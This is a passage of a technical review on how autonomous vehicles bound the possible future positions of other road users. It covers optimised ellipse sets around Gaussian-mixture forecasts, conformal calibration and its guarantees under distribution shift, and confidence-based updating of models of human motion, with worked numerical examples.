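The smallest set that holds all the probability depends only on the limits of the true distribution, not on its shape between them. In the worked example, if the driver chooses a constant acceleration from a distribution that is positive everywhere between −4 and 4 m/s², the set after three seconds runs from 12.5 to 48 metres, whether the driver brakes hard once in ten trips or once in a million. Recorded driving contains the least information about the distribution's limits.

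Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculate how expensive it is to find such limits from random samples. To recover a reachable set to within a distance r, the number of samples must in the worst case grow roughly as

(e^(LT) / r)ⁿ

where n is the number of state variables, T is the horizon and L limits how fast neighbouring trajectories can move apart. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples with two variables and sixteen times as many with four. The matching upper bound assumes that samples fall everywhere in the starting set with at least some minimum density. Recorded traffic offers no such minimum, since a dataset may contain thousands of cars that stop at a red light and not one that runs it.

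### The smallest set for a Gaussian mixture

The theorem cannot be applied directly to a predictor that returns a Gaussian mixture, because a Gaussian density never reaches zero and the only set that holds all the probability is the whole plane. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set that holds at least a share τ of the probability, such as 0.95. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues had posed the same problem for recorded trajectories, one type of behaviour at a time. When τ is below 1, the equivalence with F(t) no longer holds, and the set leaves out the futures the predictor gives the lowest density.

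Searching over every possible shape would be too slow, so FORCE-OPT considers only ellipses centred on the modes. For a mode with centre μ_k and covariance S_k, the ellipse is

E_k = { x : (x − μ_k)ᵀ S_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k) ≤ c_k }

It extends √c_k standard deviations in every direction. Let a_k be the product of the standard deviations along the ellipse's two axes. The ellipse then has an area of π a_k c_k and contains a share 1 − e^(−c_k/2) of its own mode. Writing p_k for the weight of each mode, to avoid confusion with the number π, the program is

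minimise π a₁c₁ + … + π a_K c_K

subject to p₁(1 − e^(−c₁/2)) + … + p_K(1 − e^(−c_K/2)) ≥ τ, with every c_k ≥ 0

The objective is linear, and the left side of the constraint is concave because each further increase in c_k adds less probability than the one before. The program is therefore convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

The result depends on working in two dimensions. With three or more, the probability inside an ellipsoid rises slowly at first and then faster as c_k grows, so the constraint is no longer concave. FORCE-OPT's sets therefore cover position, not heading or speed.

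The program counts overlapping areas twice, and for each ellipse it includes only the probability from that ellipse's own mode. When ellipses overlap, their union therefore holds at least τ of the predicted probability but may be larger than necessary. When the modes are far apart, neither simplification matters, and the ellipses come very close to the smallest possible set of any shape.

### An example with two modes

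Suppose a predictor expects a car at a junction to go straight on with probability 0.8 and turn left with probability 0.2. The distribution for each option is circular, with a standard deviation of 1 metre for going straight and 2 metres for turning, so a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 4. With τ = 0.95, the set may leave out 5 per cent of the probability.

At the best solution, an extra square metre must add the same probability whichever ellipse it enlarges, because otherwise moving area from one ellipse to the other would improve the result. For mode k, the added probability is p_k e^(−c_k/2) / (2π a_k), so each mode's probability outside its ellipse, p_k e^(−c_k/2), must be proportional to a_k.

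The 5 per cent is accordingly split in the ratio 1 to 4, with 1 per cent left out of the straight-on mode and 4 per cent out of the turn:

0.8 e^(−c₁/2) = 0.01, so c₁ = 8.76 and the radius is 2.96 metres

0.2 e^(−c₂/2) = 0.04, so c₂ = 3.22 and the radius is 3.59 metres

The total area is π(8.76 + 4 × 3.22), or about 68 m². Separate 95 per cent ellipses around the two modes would also contain 95 per cent of the probability, but with c = 5.99 for both, their total area would be 94 m². FORCE-OPT reduces the area by more than a quarter by covering 98.75 per cent of the likely, compact mode and only 80 per cent of the less likely, more spread-out left-turn mode. If the car turns left, the set misses it one time in five, even if the predictor is exactly right.

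### How a rare manoeuvre drops out

The left turn's ellipse shrinks as the turn becomes less likely. It disappears at a weight of 4 per cent, because leaving out the whole mode then stays within that mode's share of the 5 per cent.

| Probability of the left turn | Radius, straight on | Radius, left turn | Share of left turns covered | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.96 m | 3.59 m | 80% | 68 m² |
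| 10% | 3.00 m | 2.71 m | 60% | 51 m² |
| 5% | 3.02 m | 1.34 m | 20% | 34 m² |
| 4% | 3.02 m | 0 | 0 | 29 m² |
| 3% | 2.79 m | 0 | 0 | 24 m² |

The cut-off also depends on the spread. If both modes had a standard deviation of 1 metre, the turn would drop out at a weight of 2.5 per cent. Predicted paths are often most uncertain for rare manoeuvres, so these tend to have both a low weight and a wide spread, and the program removes them first. FORCE-OPT also solves the program separately for each time step. A turn with a weight of 3 per cent can therefore be in the set after one second, while its spread is still small, and be missing after three.

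If each driver has a 3 per cent chance of turning left, a self-driving car that meets 100 such drivers in a day would see about three of them turn. If the two modes are 20 metres apart after three seconds, a turning car will be about 17 metres outside the set, possibly in the self-driving car's path. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a set can miss very little probability and still be far from some of the places a system can reach.

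Widening the set afterwards does not restore the missing turn. Both the calibration step and the confidence filter in FORCE-OPT multiply all the covariances by a common factor. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this leaves every c_k unchanged, because all the areas grow in proportion. An ellipse with c = 0 is a single point, and it stays one at any scale. The set can include the turning car only if the straight-on ellipse grows to a radius of 20 metres, which takes a 51-fold increase in variance and covers about 1,260 m².

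Raising τ works better. At τ = 0.99, a left turn with a 3 per cent probability gets an ellipse of radius 3.25 metres, which covers 73 per cent of such turns. The total area rises from 24 to 72 m².

Limiting the number of modes can also leave out a manoeuvre. Paparusso, Kousik and colleagues (2024), in *ZAPP! Zonotope Agreement of Prediction and Planning for Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance*, draw a zonotope around each predicted mode, but their planner uses only the two most probable modes of each of the three nearest road users. If a road user's modes have weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the planner leaves out the third, which has a predicted probability of 20%.

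### How the two routes compare

The control route accounts for how cars move. If a car travels at a steady 10 m/s with a turn rate anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2 rad/s, its possible positions after three seconds form a shallow arc. The arc is 30 metres ahead of the starting point in the middle and 28.2 metres ahead at its ends, which are 8.7 metres to either side. An ellipse of the same width centred 30 metres ahead has its tips 31.2 metres from the starting point, where the car cannot be because it has travelled only 30 metres. The ellipse would have to be larger to include the ends of the arc, and it would then cover even more places that the car cannot reach.

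This advantage is greatest over short times. Muthali and colleagues compared their sets with those of a method that uses no motion model. On the nuScenes driving dataset, both methods' sets contained all three neighbours at least 96 per cent of the time.

| Time ahead | Average set size, control bounds | Average set size, no motion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 39 m² | 425 m² |
| 1.5 s | 462 m² | 683 m² |
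| 3 s | 3,713 m² | 1,814 m² |

A car's current speed almost determines its position half a second ahead, and a motion model uses this. At three seconds, the control route's sets cover about half a football pitch because they allow for drivers who hold an extreme control input the whole time, which few do.

Position sets also leave gaps between time steps. Paparusso and colleagues fill these gaps by stretching each zonotope halfway towards those at the previous and next time steps. In a simulated hallway with ten moving obstacles, their robot crashed in 3.3 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for a planner that checked only at the time steps. That planner also used a different predictor, so the gaps may account for only part of the difference.

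The position route works well with a predictor that has several modes, because it draws a region around each one. Nakamura and Bansal use a single normal distribution over the controls, and its centre can fall between two options. If a car is equally likely to turn left or right at 0.3 rad/s, their trimming rule gives control bounds of about −0.03 to 0.03 rad/s, which include neither turn. The comparison method with three standard deviations avoids this by computing a separate set for every mode and taking their union. It does not use the modes' weights, so even a left turn with a probability of 3 per cent stays in the set, which makes the region to avoid larger.

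The position route is usually faster. In Chakraborty and colleagues' timings, FORCE-OPT took 0.022 seconds, the method with separate control bounds for each mode took 0.187 seconds, and their version of Nakamura and Bansal's method took 0.155 seconds. A car that repeats the check ten times a second has 0.1 seconds for each check. Computing in advance can reverse the order. Nakamura and Bansal trained a neural network on a family of tubes, and report that checking one tube for a collision took 0.0037 seconds on average.

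Both routes depend on the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) describes how the predicted regions can shrink almost to points and miss the true position. If the straight-on mode in the two-mode example had a standard deviation of 0.1 metres instead of 1, FORCE-OPT would cover 99.98 per cent of it with a circle only 0.42 metres in radius. A narrow range of predicted controls also shrinks the reachable set on the control route, although the motion model still spreads that range over a growing distance. The paper argues that training predictors to produce reliable uncertainty estimates is better than correcting their regions afterwards.

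This dependence is more dangerous when other road users behave in unfamiliar ways. When Paparusso and colleagues trained their predictor on obstacles that reacted to one another differently from those in the test, the crash rate rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent.

A planner can estimate the control bounds without a predictor. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, fit the smallest ellipse around an initial guess and the accelerations that a particular driver has used so far, along the road and sideways. Whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the system enlarges the ellipse and recomputes the reachable set. The method uses no training data that could bias the bounds. However, the ellipse never shrinks, so if the initial guess includes every physically possible control, the reachable set stays a worst-case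 set. If the guess is narrower and a driver who has cruised gently for a minute brakes hard, the bounds don't include that braking until it has begun.

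## What does calibration guarantee, and can the guarantee survive a shift?

Both ways of drawing a set from a predictor depend on the predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty, which is often too small. Calibration corrects for this. Engineers run the predictor on driving data it did not train on, measure how far each forecast was from what happened, and enlarge the sets until they contain a chosen share of the true outcomes. The usual method, conformal prediction, dates from 1999. It works with any predictor and any distribution of errors, but it assumes that new traffic resembles the calibration data.

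### Split conformal prediction

FORCE-OPT uses the version called split conformal prediction. It divides the recorded data in two: one part trains the predictor, and the other, the calibration set, only measures its errors. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series Using Linear Complementarity Programming*, set out the recipe. The engineer picks a score that grows as the forecast gets worse, such as the distance between the predicted and the true position, and computes it for each of the n calibration cases. If the sets may miss a share ε of outcomes, the threshold q is the score whose rank, counted from the smallest, is

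k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

The prediction set for a new case contains every position whose score is at most q. If the score is the distance from the predicted position, the set is a disc of radius q around that position.

Suppose an engineer has 19 held-out forecasts of where a car will be in three seconds. Their errors, from smallest to largest, are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.1, 3.7, 4.6 and 7.9 metres. For 90 per cent coverage, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is the 18th smallest error, 4.6 metres.

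The guarantee comes from ranking the next car's error together with the 19 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It is at most 4.6 metres if its rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18 in 20. Independent cases from the same source are always exchangeable.

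A higher coverage target needs more data. For 95 per cent the rank is 19, which gives a radius of 7.9 metres. For 99 per cent the rank is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method returns a set of infinite size. It needs at least 99 calibration cases to give a finite set at that level.

### What FORCE-OPT's factors show about its predictor

A disc of fixed radius ignores what the predictor knows about direction and about its own uncertainty. FORCE-OPT keeps its ellipses and calibrates their size. Its score is the smallest factor by which all the covariances must grow for the set to include the true position x:

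score = the smallest, over the modes k, of (x − μ_k)ᵀ S_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k) / c_k

Scaling the covariances leaves every c_k unchanged, so FORCE-OPT solves its optimisation problem only once per forecast. In the two-mode example, the straight-on mode had a standard deviation of 1 metre and c₁ = 8.76. A car that ends up 5 metres from the centre of that mode, and far from the other, scores 25 / 8.76 = 2.85. Multiplying the variances by 2.85 multiplies the circle's radius by √2.85 = 1.69, from 2.96 metres to 5. A score below 1 means the original set already contained the car.

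Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated on 35,220 examples with a target of 95 per cent and computed a separate factor for each of six prediction steps.

| Prediction step | Variance factor, one mode | Variance factor, five modes | Radius multiplied by, five modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.18 | 1.92 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 11.73 | 6.10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 21.63 | 11.20 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 32.84 | 17.43 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 43.99 | 24.05 | 4.9 |
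| 6 | 53.44 | 31.72 | 5.6 |

If the predictor's distributions were right and τ were also 0.95, every factor would be close to 1. Instead, the calibrated set at the sixth step covers 32 times the area of the original. The factors depend partly on τ, because a smaller τ gives smaller ellipses before calibration. But a constant τ cannot explain the factor's 16-fold rise from the first step to the last. The predictor's errors grow with time much faster than the spread it predicts.

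The factors are smaller with five modes because one of the extra modes is often closer to the truth than the most likely one.

A predictor can get a large factor even if only a few of its forecasts were badly overconfident, because the 95 per cent threshold depends on the worst forecasts. Suppose a predictor is accurate in nine scenes out of ten and far off in the tenth. Its large factor applies to all ten scenes, so the sets become much too wide in the nine where the predictor was right.

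Covering the rare left turn that the optimisation dropped would require a factor of about 51, but calibration does not have to produce a factor that large. If turning cars make up 3 per cent of the calibration set, the method can miss all of them and still be within the 5 per cent of cases it is allowed to miss.

### The bound for a fixed calibration set

The 90 per cent in the small example is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The engineer collects only one, and the car uses the resulting radius for every forecast. With only 19 cases, about one calibration set in twelve gives a radius whose true coverage is below 80 per cent.

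Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a bound for this situation. If the n calibration cases are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the engineer has drawn a calibration set for which

miss rate ≤ ε + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Vovk's proof gives a plus sign in front of the square root, but Chakraborty and colleagues print a minus sign when they cite this result. The minus sign cannot be right there, because a smaller calibration set would then give a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and 100 cases, the miss rate would have to be below −10 per cent. A minus sign is correct when choosing the calibration level. To guarantee a miss rate of 5 per cent, the engineer subtracts the square-root term from 5 per cent and calibrates at the resulting stricter level. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) apply the bound this way in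 *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*.

The sign of the square-root term makes little numerical difference to FORCE-OPT. With 35,220 independent examples and δ = 0.01, the term is 0.8 percentage points, so the bound on the miss rate is 5.8 per cent instead of 4.2 per cent.

The measured coverage fell short by much more than that. In Singapore, where the predictor was trained, FORCE-OPT's sets contained the true trajectory 89.95 per cent of the time, so they missed it twice as often as the target allows. One likely reason is that each step has its own factor, while Chakraborty and colleagues define coverage as the share of true trajectories that fall inside the set. If a trajectory counts as a miss when it leaves the set at any step, six steps with a 5 per cent miss rate each can lead to misses on up to 30 per cent of trajectories.

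In Boston, a city the predictor had not seen, coverage was 90.06 per cent. Average coverage therefore held in the new city, although the method's guarantee does not apply there.

### Frames from the same drive

A second possible reason for the shortfall is that the examples were not independent. Two frames recorded a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a forecast that is wrong in one is usually wrong in the other. If the 35,220 examples were only as informative as 500 independent ones, the square-root term would be 6.8 percentage points instead of 0.8.

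Cleaveland and colleagues point out that the time steps of a single trajectory are not exchangeable either, so they treat each whole trajectory as one calibration case. A simple way to cover all T steps of a forecast at once is to allow each step a miss rate of only ε/T. For 95 per cent coverage over six steps, each step then needs 99.2 per cent coverage, which makes the sets large.

Their alternative is a single score for the whole trajectory. If R_t is the error at step t, the score is

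R = max(a₁R₁, a₂R₂, …, a_T R_T)

The weights a_t are smaller for later steps, so that the large errors at those steps do not determine the threshold on their own. The radius at step t is q/a_t. An optimisation program chooses the weights that give the smallest threshold on one part of the calibration data, and the final threshold is then calculated from a second part. The method needs this extra data because using the same cases for both tasks would break the guarantee.

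The chance of a miss also grows over a drive. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, prove that if each of k checks has a miss rate of at most ε, the probability of at least one miss along the path is at most kε. With ε = 0.05, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 checks, or two seconds for a car that checks ten times a second. Most misses are harmless, but 95 per cent coverage per forecast guarantees almost nothing about a whole journey.

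### An average over easy and hard scenes

Suppose one driver in a hundred does something the predictor never expects. A set with 95 per cent coverage can miss every one of these drivers, because they account for only one of the five misses allowed per hundred.

Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, found that calibration can meet its coverage target overall but miss it on some roads. Their predictor estimates how far a simulated vehicle with faulty steering or wheel motors will stray from its own planned path. It does not predict the motion of other road users. With a target of 90 per cent, ordinary calibration covered 90.8 per cent of 4,000 test runs, but coverage was 94.3 per cent on straighter lanes and only 84.8 per cent on more curved ones. When the researchers calibrated the two groups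 separately, coverage was 90.5 and 90.8 per cent.

Separate calibration helps only if engineers choose the right groups in advance and have enough data for each. They can calibrate separately for buses or for roundabouts, but they can't define a group for behaviour that nobody has recorded. Making the groups ever smaller doesn't solve this. Vovk proves that a method that guarantees the chosen coverage for each individual input, whatever the data distribution, would usually have to return infinitely large sets. The result applies to inputs that never repeat exactly, such as traffic scenes.

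### Correcting the level after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption that new data resemble old data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the system change its own level as it observes outcomes. If ε is the target miss rate and ε_t is the level used for forecast t, the next level is

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + λ(ε − m_t)

Here m_t is 1 if the truth fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises the level slightly. Gibbs and Candès used λ = 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 5 per cent, each miss then lowers the level by 0.00475 and each hit raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss.

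The guarantee is that, after T forecasts,

| average miss rate − ε | ≤ ( max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + λ ) / (λT)

The proof makes no assumptions about how drivers behave. If the level falls below zero, the method returns an infinite set, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. A level above one gives an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ. The corrections cannot add up to more than the width of that range, which limits how far the number of misses can drift from the target.

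The difficulty for a car is how long the average takes to approach the target. With λ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.05, the gap between them after T forecasts is at most 191/T. Guaranteeing a gap of one percentage point or less takes 19,100 forecasts, or about 32 minutes at ten forecasts a second. A dangerous encounter lasts a few seconds, and over 50 forecasts the bound is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

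A larger step size reacts faster but makes the sets unstable. With λ = 0.05, the average is within a percentage point of the target after 2,000 forecasts, a little over three minutes. But two misses in a row push the level below zero, and the method then returns infinite sets for about 18 forecasts. A car would have to replace these with worst-case sets or stop.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices with a coverage target of 90 per cent. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with a fixed level failed to cover the swings in the price of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version kept its coverage close to the target. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, or about two years, and an average over that long can stay near the target despite a bad week. An investor may be able to absorb such a week, but a car can crash if it misjudges another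 driver for two seconds.

The correction also arrives late. Gibbs and Candès assume each forecast's outcome is known before the next one is made. A car has to wait three seconds to score a three-second forecast, and by then it has made 30 more. Confidence filters, which compare the latest observed movement with the forecast, react sooner.

Dixit and colleagues brought the method to motion planning in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2023), and Liang and colleagues use it in a planner that needs no calibration set. The guarantee still holds only on average across forecasts. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the ordinary guarantee but says it holds under any unknown shift. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it insufficient for self-driving cars. A method useless for driving could meet a 5 per cent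 error target exactly by returning the whole plane for 19 forecasts and an empty set for the twentieth.

### Covering every distribution within a chosen distance

If engineers know how the mix of situations has changed, they can reweight the calibration cases. Suppose buses make up 2 per cent of the calibration set and 10 per cent of the traffic on a new route. Each bus then counts five times, and each other vehicle slightly less than once. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, and Gibbs and Candès note two conditions for it. The engineers must know the ratio of new to old frequencies accurately, and the link between situation and outcome must stay the same, so the method handles covariate shift but not concept shift.

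Robust conformal prediction is for when engineers don't know how the traffic has changed but can put an upper bound on the change. It makes the threshold large enough for every distribution of scores within a chosen distance of the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for several kinds of distance.

One is total variation. Two distributions are within a total variation distance r if changing a share r of the cases, in any way, can turn one into the other. In the worst case, every changed case becomes a miss, so the threshold must rise from the 1 − ε quantile to the 1 − ε + r quantile, apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set. In the example with 19 errors, a 90 per cent target with r = 0.05 requires the 95 per cent threshold, which increases the radius from 4.6 to 7.9 metres.

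This protection becomes useless once r reaches ε, because the threshold is then infinite. At a target of 95 per cent, the method can tolerate arbitrary changes in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, so it offers no useful protection on a route where one driver in ten behaves in a new way.

A second kind of distance limits how much each score can rise. If no score rises by more than e, adding e to the threshold preserves the guarantee, so an allowance of half a metre raises a 4.6-metre threshold to 5.1 metres. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines the two kinds by allowing a small share r of scores to change arbitrarily and the rest to rise by at most e. The threshold is then roughly the 1 − ε + r quantile plus e.

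Someone still has to choose r and e. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge, and that engineers could treat it as a setting to tune by experiment. Past shifts offer a rough guide: Navarro and colleagues found that errors in predicted end position rose by up to 37 per cent on unfamiliar road layouts. If every error in the example grew by that much, the radius would have to rise from 4.6 to 6.3 metres. But a margin based on unfamiliar layouts may be far too small for an unfamiliar kind of driver.

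The relevant distance is between the scores, and it can differ greatly from the visible change in traffic. A new city may look very different but barely change the predictor's errors, as FORCE-OPT's coverage in Boston suggests. A road that looks familiar can produce much larger errors if local drivers have changed their habits.

### Calibration data for the conditions of the moment

A single margin that covers every condition will be too large for most of them. Rahaman and colleagues try to reduce the margin by calibrating for conditions the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model (a neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise) on prediction errors recorded under a range of conditions. On the road, the car measures the current condition, and the model generates matching synthetic errors that replace the calibration set. Generating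 whole trajectories would also work, but it takes longer.

The score is the largest error over all road users, all times and all prediction steps, with each error divided by a typical size σ for its kind. One threshold therefore covers the whole encounter, unlike FORCE-OPT's separate factor for each step. The radius for a particular road user and prediction step is

radius = σ × (q + m)

where q is the threshold from the synthetic errors and m is a robust margin, in case the generated errors differ from the real ones.

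The margin now only has to cover the generator's mistakes, which engineers can measure. Rahaman and colleagues estimate the margin either by comparing generated errors with a few real ones from the same condition, or by using a mathematical bound based on how well the network removes noise from held-out data. For a condition with no real data, they pool data from the most similar conditions. The guarantee then depends on those conditions being similar enough.

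They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled car and two moving obstacles. The obstacles' destinations shifted sideways by increasing amounts across ten test settings, and the generator had trained on only five of them. The observed condition was the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period, so the test did not include traffic density or visibility. Both versions with a robust margin kept coverage at the 90 per cent target in all ten settings. Synthetic data without the margin still led to some safety violations when the car could not replan, which suggests that the generator alone was not accurate enough.

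The main assumption is that the measured condition captures whatever has changed. Traffic density may help predict how closely cars follow each other, but it is little help in predicting whether the next driver will make a U-turn from the wrong lane. The method therefore works better for gradual changes that affect everyone on the road than for one driver's odd behaviour.

It also takes computing time. The planner alone needed about 0.042 seconds per step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, the total stayed under 0.5 seconds, but each simulation step was 0.125 seconds, so a total near 0.5 seconds would be too slow to replan at every step.

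### When the car's own plan causes the shift

Calibration can itself cause a shift, called an endogenous shift, when other road users respond to the car's new margins. FORCE-OPT's factors, for example, come from recordings of a car that was not using them, so they don't reflect any such response. Rahaman and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work.

Suppose the first calibration gives a margin of 2 metres, and the behaviour this margin causes raises the required margin to 3 metres. If each extra metre of margin adds half a metre to the errors, repeated recalibration gives margins of 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 metres, which approach 4. At 4 metres, the behaviour the margin causes requires no further increase. If each extra metre added 1.2 metres to the errors, the margins would grow without limit.

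Binny and Dixit turn this repetition into a method. The car drives with the current margin, records how others respond, recalibrates, and moves most of the way to the new margin. The process stops when the margin barely changes. They prove that it settles if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how strongly traffic responds to the margin, and the second is how strongly the calibrated margin responds to the traffic. The guarantee applies only to the final margin, so the car lacks it while the process is still running.

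They compared this with a single calibration in simulations of two and three vehicles, giving both approaches the same total data. The figures are the share of forecasts in which a vehicle's true position was outside its set.

| Calibration | Two vehicles (limit 15%) | Three vehicles (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.3% | 40.4% |
| Repeated | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Repeated, with the predictor retrained each time | 4.1% | 7.1% |

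A single calibration was much too cautious in one test and much too optimistic in the other, so engineers cannot assume that a more careful car makes its neighbours easier to predict. The tests also differed in how many vehicles used calibrated margins, with one of two in the smaller test and all three in the larger.

The 0.3 per cent may exaggerate how cautious that calibration was. Calibration uses only each drive's largest error at each prediction step, but the table counts individual forecasts, so the figures should be well below the limits even without a shift. For the same reason, 40.4 per cent is worse than it looks, and the 11.0 per cent for repeated calibration clearly misses the target. Binny and Dixit also report that in the three-vehicle test the margins started to change again when they ran more rounds without retraining, so the apparent settling point was unstable.

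Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee at every round. Their car starts with a radius large enough to be safe and shrinks it gradually. After each round it calibrates a threshold q on the behaviour it has just observed, then adds a margin for the way others may respond to its next plan:

next radius = q + β × (change in the car's controls)

The number β limits how far another road user's path can move when the car's controls change by one unit. This is robust conformal prediction with a distance that follows from the planned change. It still leaves a circular problem, because the car needs the new radius to compute its plan and the new plan to compute the radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the formula. A quicker one uses a limit κ on how much the margin can grow for each metre by which the radius changes. If the present radius r is larger than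 q, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

With r = 4 metres, q = 1.5 metres and κ = 0.3, the next radius is 2.1 metres. If q stays at 1.5 metres, the one after that is 1.6 metres. A larger κ makes the radius shrink more slowly. The safety guarantee for this formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third.

In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the predictor did not account for this. The researchers ran 1,000 encounters per round with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Their method kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. When they recalibrated each round without the extra margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54, and coverage also fell to near zero.

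A second test, with six simulated drones, used κ = 0.6, which is too high for the convergence proof to apply. The radius still shrank from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 metre after five. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every drone behaved the same way, so they responded little to the changes.

Collecting enough encounters is a practical obstacle, because each round needs many new recordings of the same kind of encounter under the new plan. A simulator can provide 1,000 from the same starting position. But a company would have to collect them from its fleet after each software change, and no two encounters on a road start in quite the same way.

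The assumption behind β is harder to satisfy, because it requires that a small change in the car's plan cause only a small change in other road users' paths. But a driver waiting to turn across the car's lane either goes or waits. If the car brakes slightly earlier, the driver may decide to go, and three seconds later will be many metres from where they would otherwise have been. A β large enough to cover that decision would keep the radius close to its cautious starting value.

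## How does the car widen the set when the predictor starts to fail?

Calibration uses recorded errors to fix the width of a reachable set before the car meets a particular road user. During the encounter, a confidence filter compares each road user's latest movement with the forecast and widens that road user's set when the two disagree. How much it widens the set depends on a number called the model confidence, β, which the car updates at every time step.

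### Confidence in a model of a walking person

The idea comes from robots that share a room with people. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, planned paths for a small drone flying near someone on foot. Their model gives every action u that the person could take in state x a value Q(x, u), which is higher for actions that lead more directly to the person's goal. The person chooses among the actions with probability

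P(u | x; β) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / (sum of e^(βQ(x, u′)) over all actions u′)

At β = 0 the model assigns every action the same probability, and as β grows it assigns almost all the probability to the best action. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model fits the person's behavior, whereas earlier researchers had usually treated it as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational under a drone's model that doesn't include the spill.

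Suppose a person 5 metres from their goal takes a one-metre step in one of four directions, and Q is minus the total distance they walk to reach the goal. A step towards the goal has a value of −5, a step to the left or right −6.1, and a step back −7. The model gives a step to the left a probability of about 1 in 59,000 when β = 10 and almost 1 in 4 when β = 0.05.

The car or drone keeps a belief b(β), a probability for each value of β, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

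new b(β) is proportional to P(observed action | x; β) × old b(β)

If 10 and 0.05 are the only candidate confidence values, one step to the left multiplies the odds in favour of 0.05 by about 15,000. A step towards the goal multiplies the odds in favour of 10 by only about 4, because that step is also fairly likely under the low-confidence model. Confidence can therefore drop sharply after one step, and here it would take about seven steps straight towards the goal to recover.

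Fisac and colleagues used around ten values of β and replayed 48 walks, recorded from 16 people, past a simulated drone. When the walkers went around a spill the drone did not know about, the drone that updated β generally kept further away from them than drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, and it reached its destination sooner. When the walkers did what the model expected, all three drones performed about equally well.

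Surprisingly, a drone with permanently low confidence flies closer to people, possibly because the planner rejected a path only if the probability of a collision at some point exceeded 1 per cent. If a person walking at 1 m/s could be anywhere within 2 metres after two seconds, with equal probability, a square with 0.3-metre sides has only a 0.7 per cent chance of containing them. Ignoring errors in its own flight, the drone could then fly through the middle of the region. A plan check based on reachable sets avoids this problem because it flags any overlap with the region, however low the probability of a collision.

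### Reachability over the person and the belief together

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, turn such a belief into a reachable set. They assume that at each moment the person may take only actions whose probability density under the current belief is at least a threshold δ. The calculation treats all these actions alike, even if some are more probable than others.

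The belief changes as the person moves, and that changes which actions pass the threshold later. The method therefore treats the belief as part of the state, alongside the person's position. If λ is the unknown feature of the person, such as which of two goals they are heading for, the belief P(λ) changes at the rate

dP/dt = γ(P₊ − P) + k(P)

P₊ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the person's current action, γ is the rate at which observations arrive, and k allows for changes in the person's intentions. The Hamilton-Jacobi method computes the forward reachable set of position and belief together. Dropping the belief from the result leaves the region where the person could be.

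Suppose the two goals lie 45 degrees to the left and right, and the person's heading has a standard deviation of 45 degrees around the direction of their goal. Walking straight ahead then has a density of 0.31 per radian under either goal, so with a threshold of δ = 0.2 the set includes that direction whatever probabilities the robot assigns to the goals. If the robot assigns the left goal a probability of 80 per cent, heading directly for the right one has a density of 0.16 per radian, so the set excludes that direction at δ = 0.2 but includes it at δ = 0.1.

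Bansal and colleagues tested a person who walked straight between the two goals towards a third that the model did not contain. An ordinary Bayesian predictor gave the middle too little probability, and the robot that relied on it collided with the person. The robot that used the reachable set passed safely. This works if the belief gives a density of at least δ to every action that is at least that likely for the real person, even if the belief is otherwise wrong.

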